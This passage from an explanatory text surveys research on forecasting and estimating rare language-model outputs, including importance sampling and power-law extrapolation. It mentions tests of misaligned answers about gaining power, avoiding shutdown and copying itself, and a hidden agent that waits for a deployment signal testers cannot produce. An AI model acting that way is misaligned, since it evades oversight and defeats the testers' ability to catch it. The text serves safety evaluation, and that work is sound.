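Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from the prompts that come closest to producing the harmful output. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p of that output, even if it is tiny. They found that for the worst prompt, −ln p tends to fall as a power of the number of prompts. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is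 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. They fit this power law to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

The tests used several Claude models from 2024 and prompts that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Such forecasts are imprecise but useful for deciding whether a risk is closer to one in a thousand or one in a billion.

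Jones and colleagues also tested misaligned actions, which are closer to the contrived scenarios. They generated 100,000 system prompts that assigned Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer had an average error of 0.05. The error was 0.14 on the questions where no test prompt had pushed this probability above one half, which are the questions where a forecast matters most. They warn that a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it does on more open-ended prompts.

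The method requires the test prompts and the later prompts to come from the same distribution. It can correct for a test that is too small, but not for one that uses the wrong kind of prompt. Even a very accurate forecast of how often a model escapes in stories would not establish how often it escapes during work tasks.

Dorman and colleagues estimate the probabilities of rare outputs for a single prompt. Their program repeatedly cuts a story short and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the change under a rule that favours unusual values of the property being measured, such as reading difficulty. Because the researchers know how strongly the rule favours these stories, they can correct for it and recover the model's original probabilities.

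They compared this with ordinary sampling, generating about 400 million tokens with each method. Ordinary sampling produced few or no examples of the most extreme stories, while the new method estimated probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller. The smallest estimates could still change substantially with more computation, but they are probably of the right order of magnitude. The method estimates how likely the model is to write a story like the one about Trurururu, not how likely such a story is in human writing.

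The frequency of a rare behaviour is harder to estimate when only an unusual prompt triggers it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods for estimating such frequencies on transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose next tokens that were the model's top prediction for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random prompts. They measured the true rates on about 4.3 billion prompts, then limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model.

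The most successful methods used importance sampling, which generates the relevant prompts more often than they would normally occur and then corrects the estimate to account for this. For example, if an output occurs on one prompt in a billion and a program makes each of the relevant prompts ten million times as common, the output occurs on one prompt in 100. Dividing by ten million gives the original rate. Wu and Hilton found such prompts using the model's gradients, which indicate how changing a token would affect the output.

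This works only if the search finds examples. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt. Nobody can feasibly find a prompt that produces a particular hash, but we can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried methods that estimate the rate from the model's activations and don't require finding an example. The better method splits the activations from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

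A method that needs no examples would be especially useful against a hidden agent like Azazel, who might wait for a sign of deployment that testers cannot produce. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution of prompts wide enough to give some probability to any input the model could receive in use, then estimating whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not satisfy it by accident. So far, they have tested their methods only on single output tokens and on prompts whose tokens they drew independently, which is far from testing a model that forms and carries out a plan.
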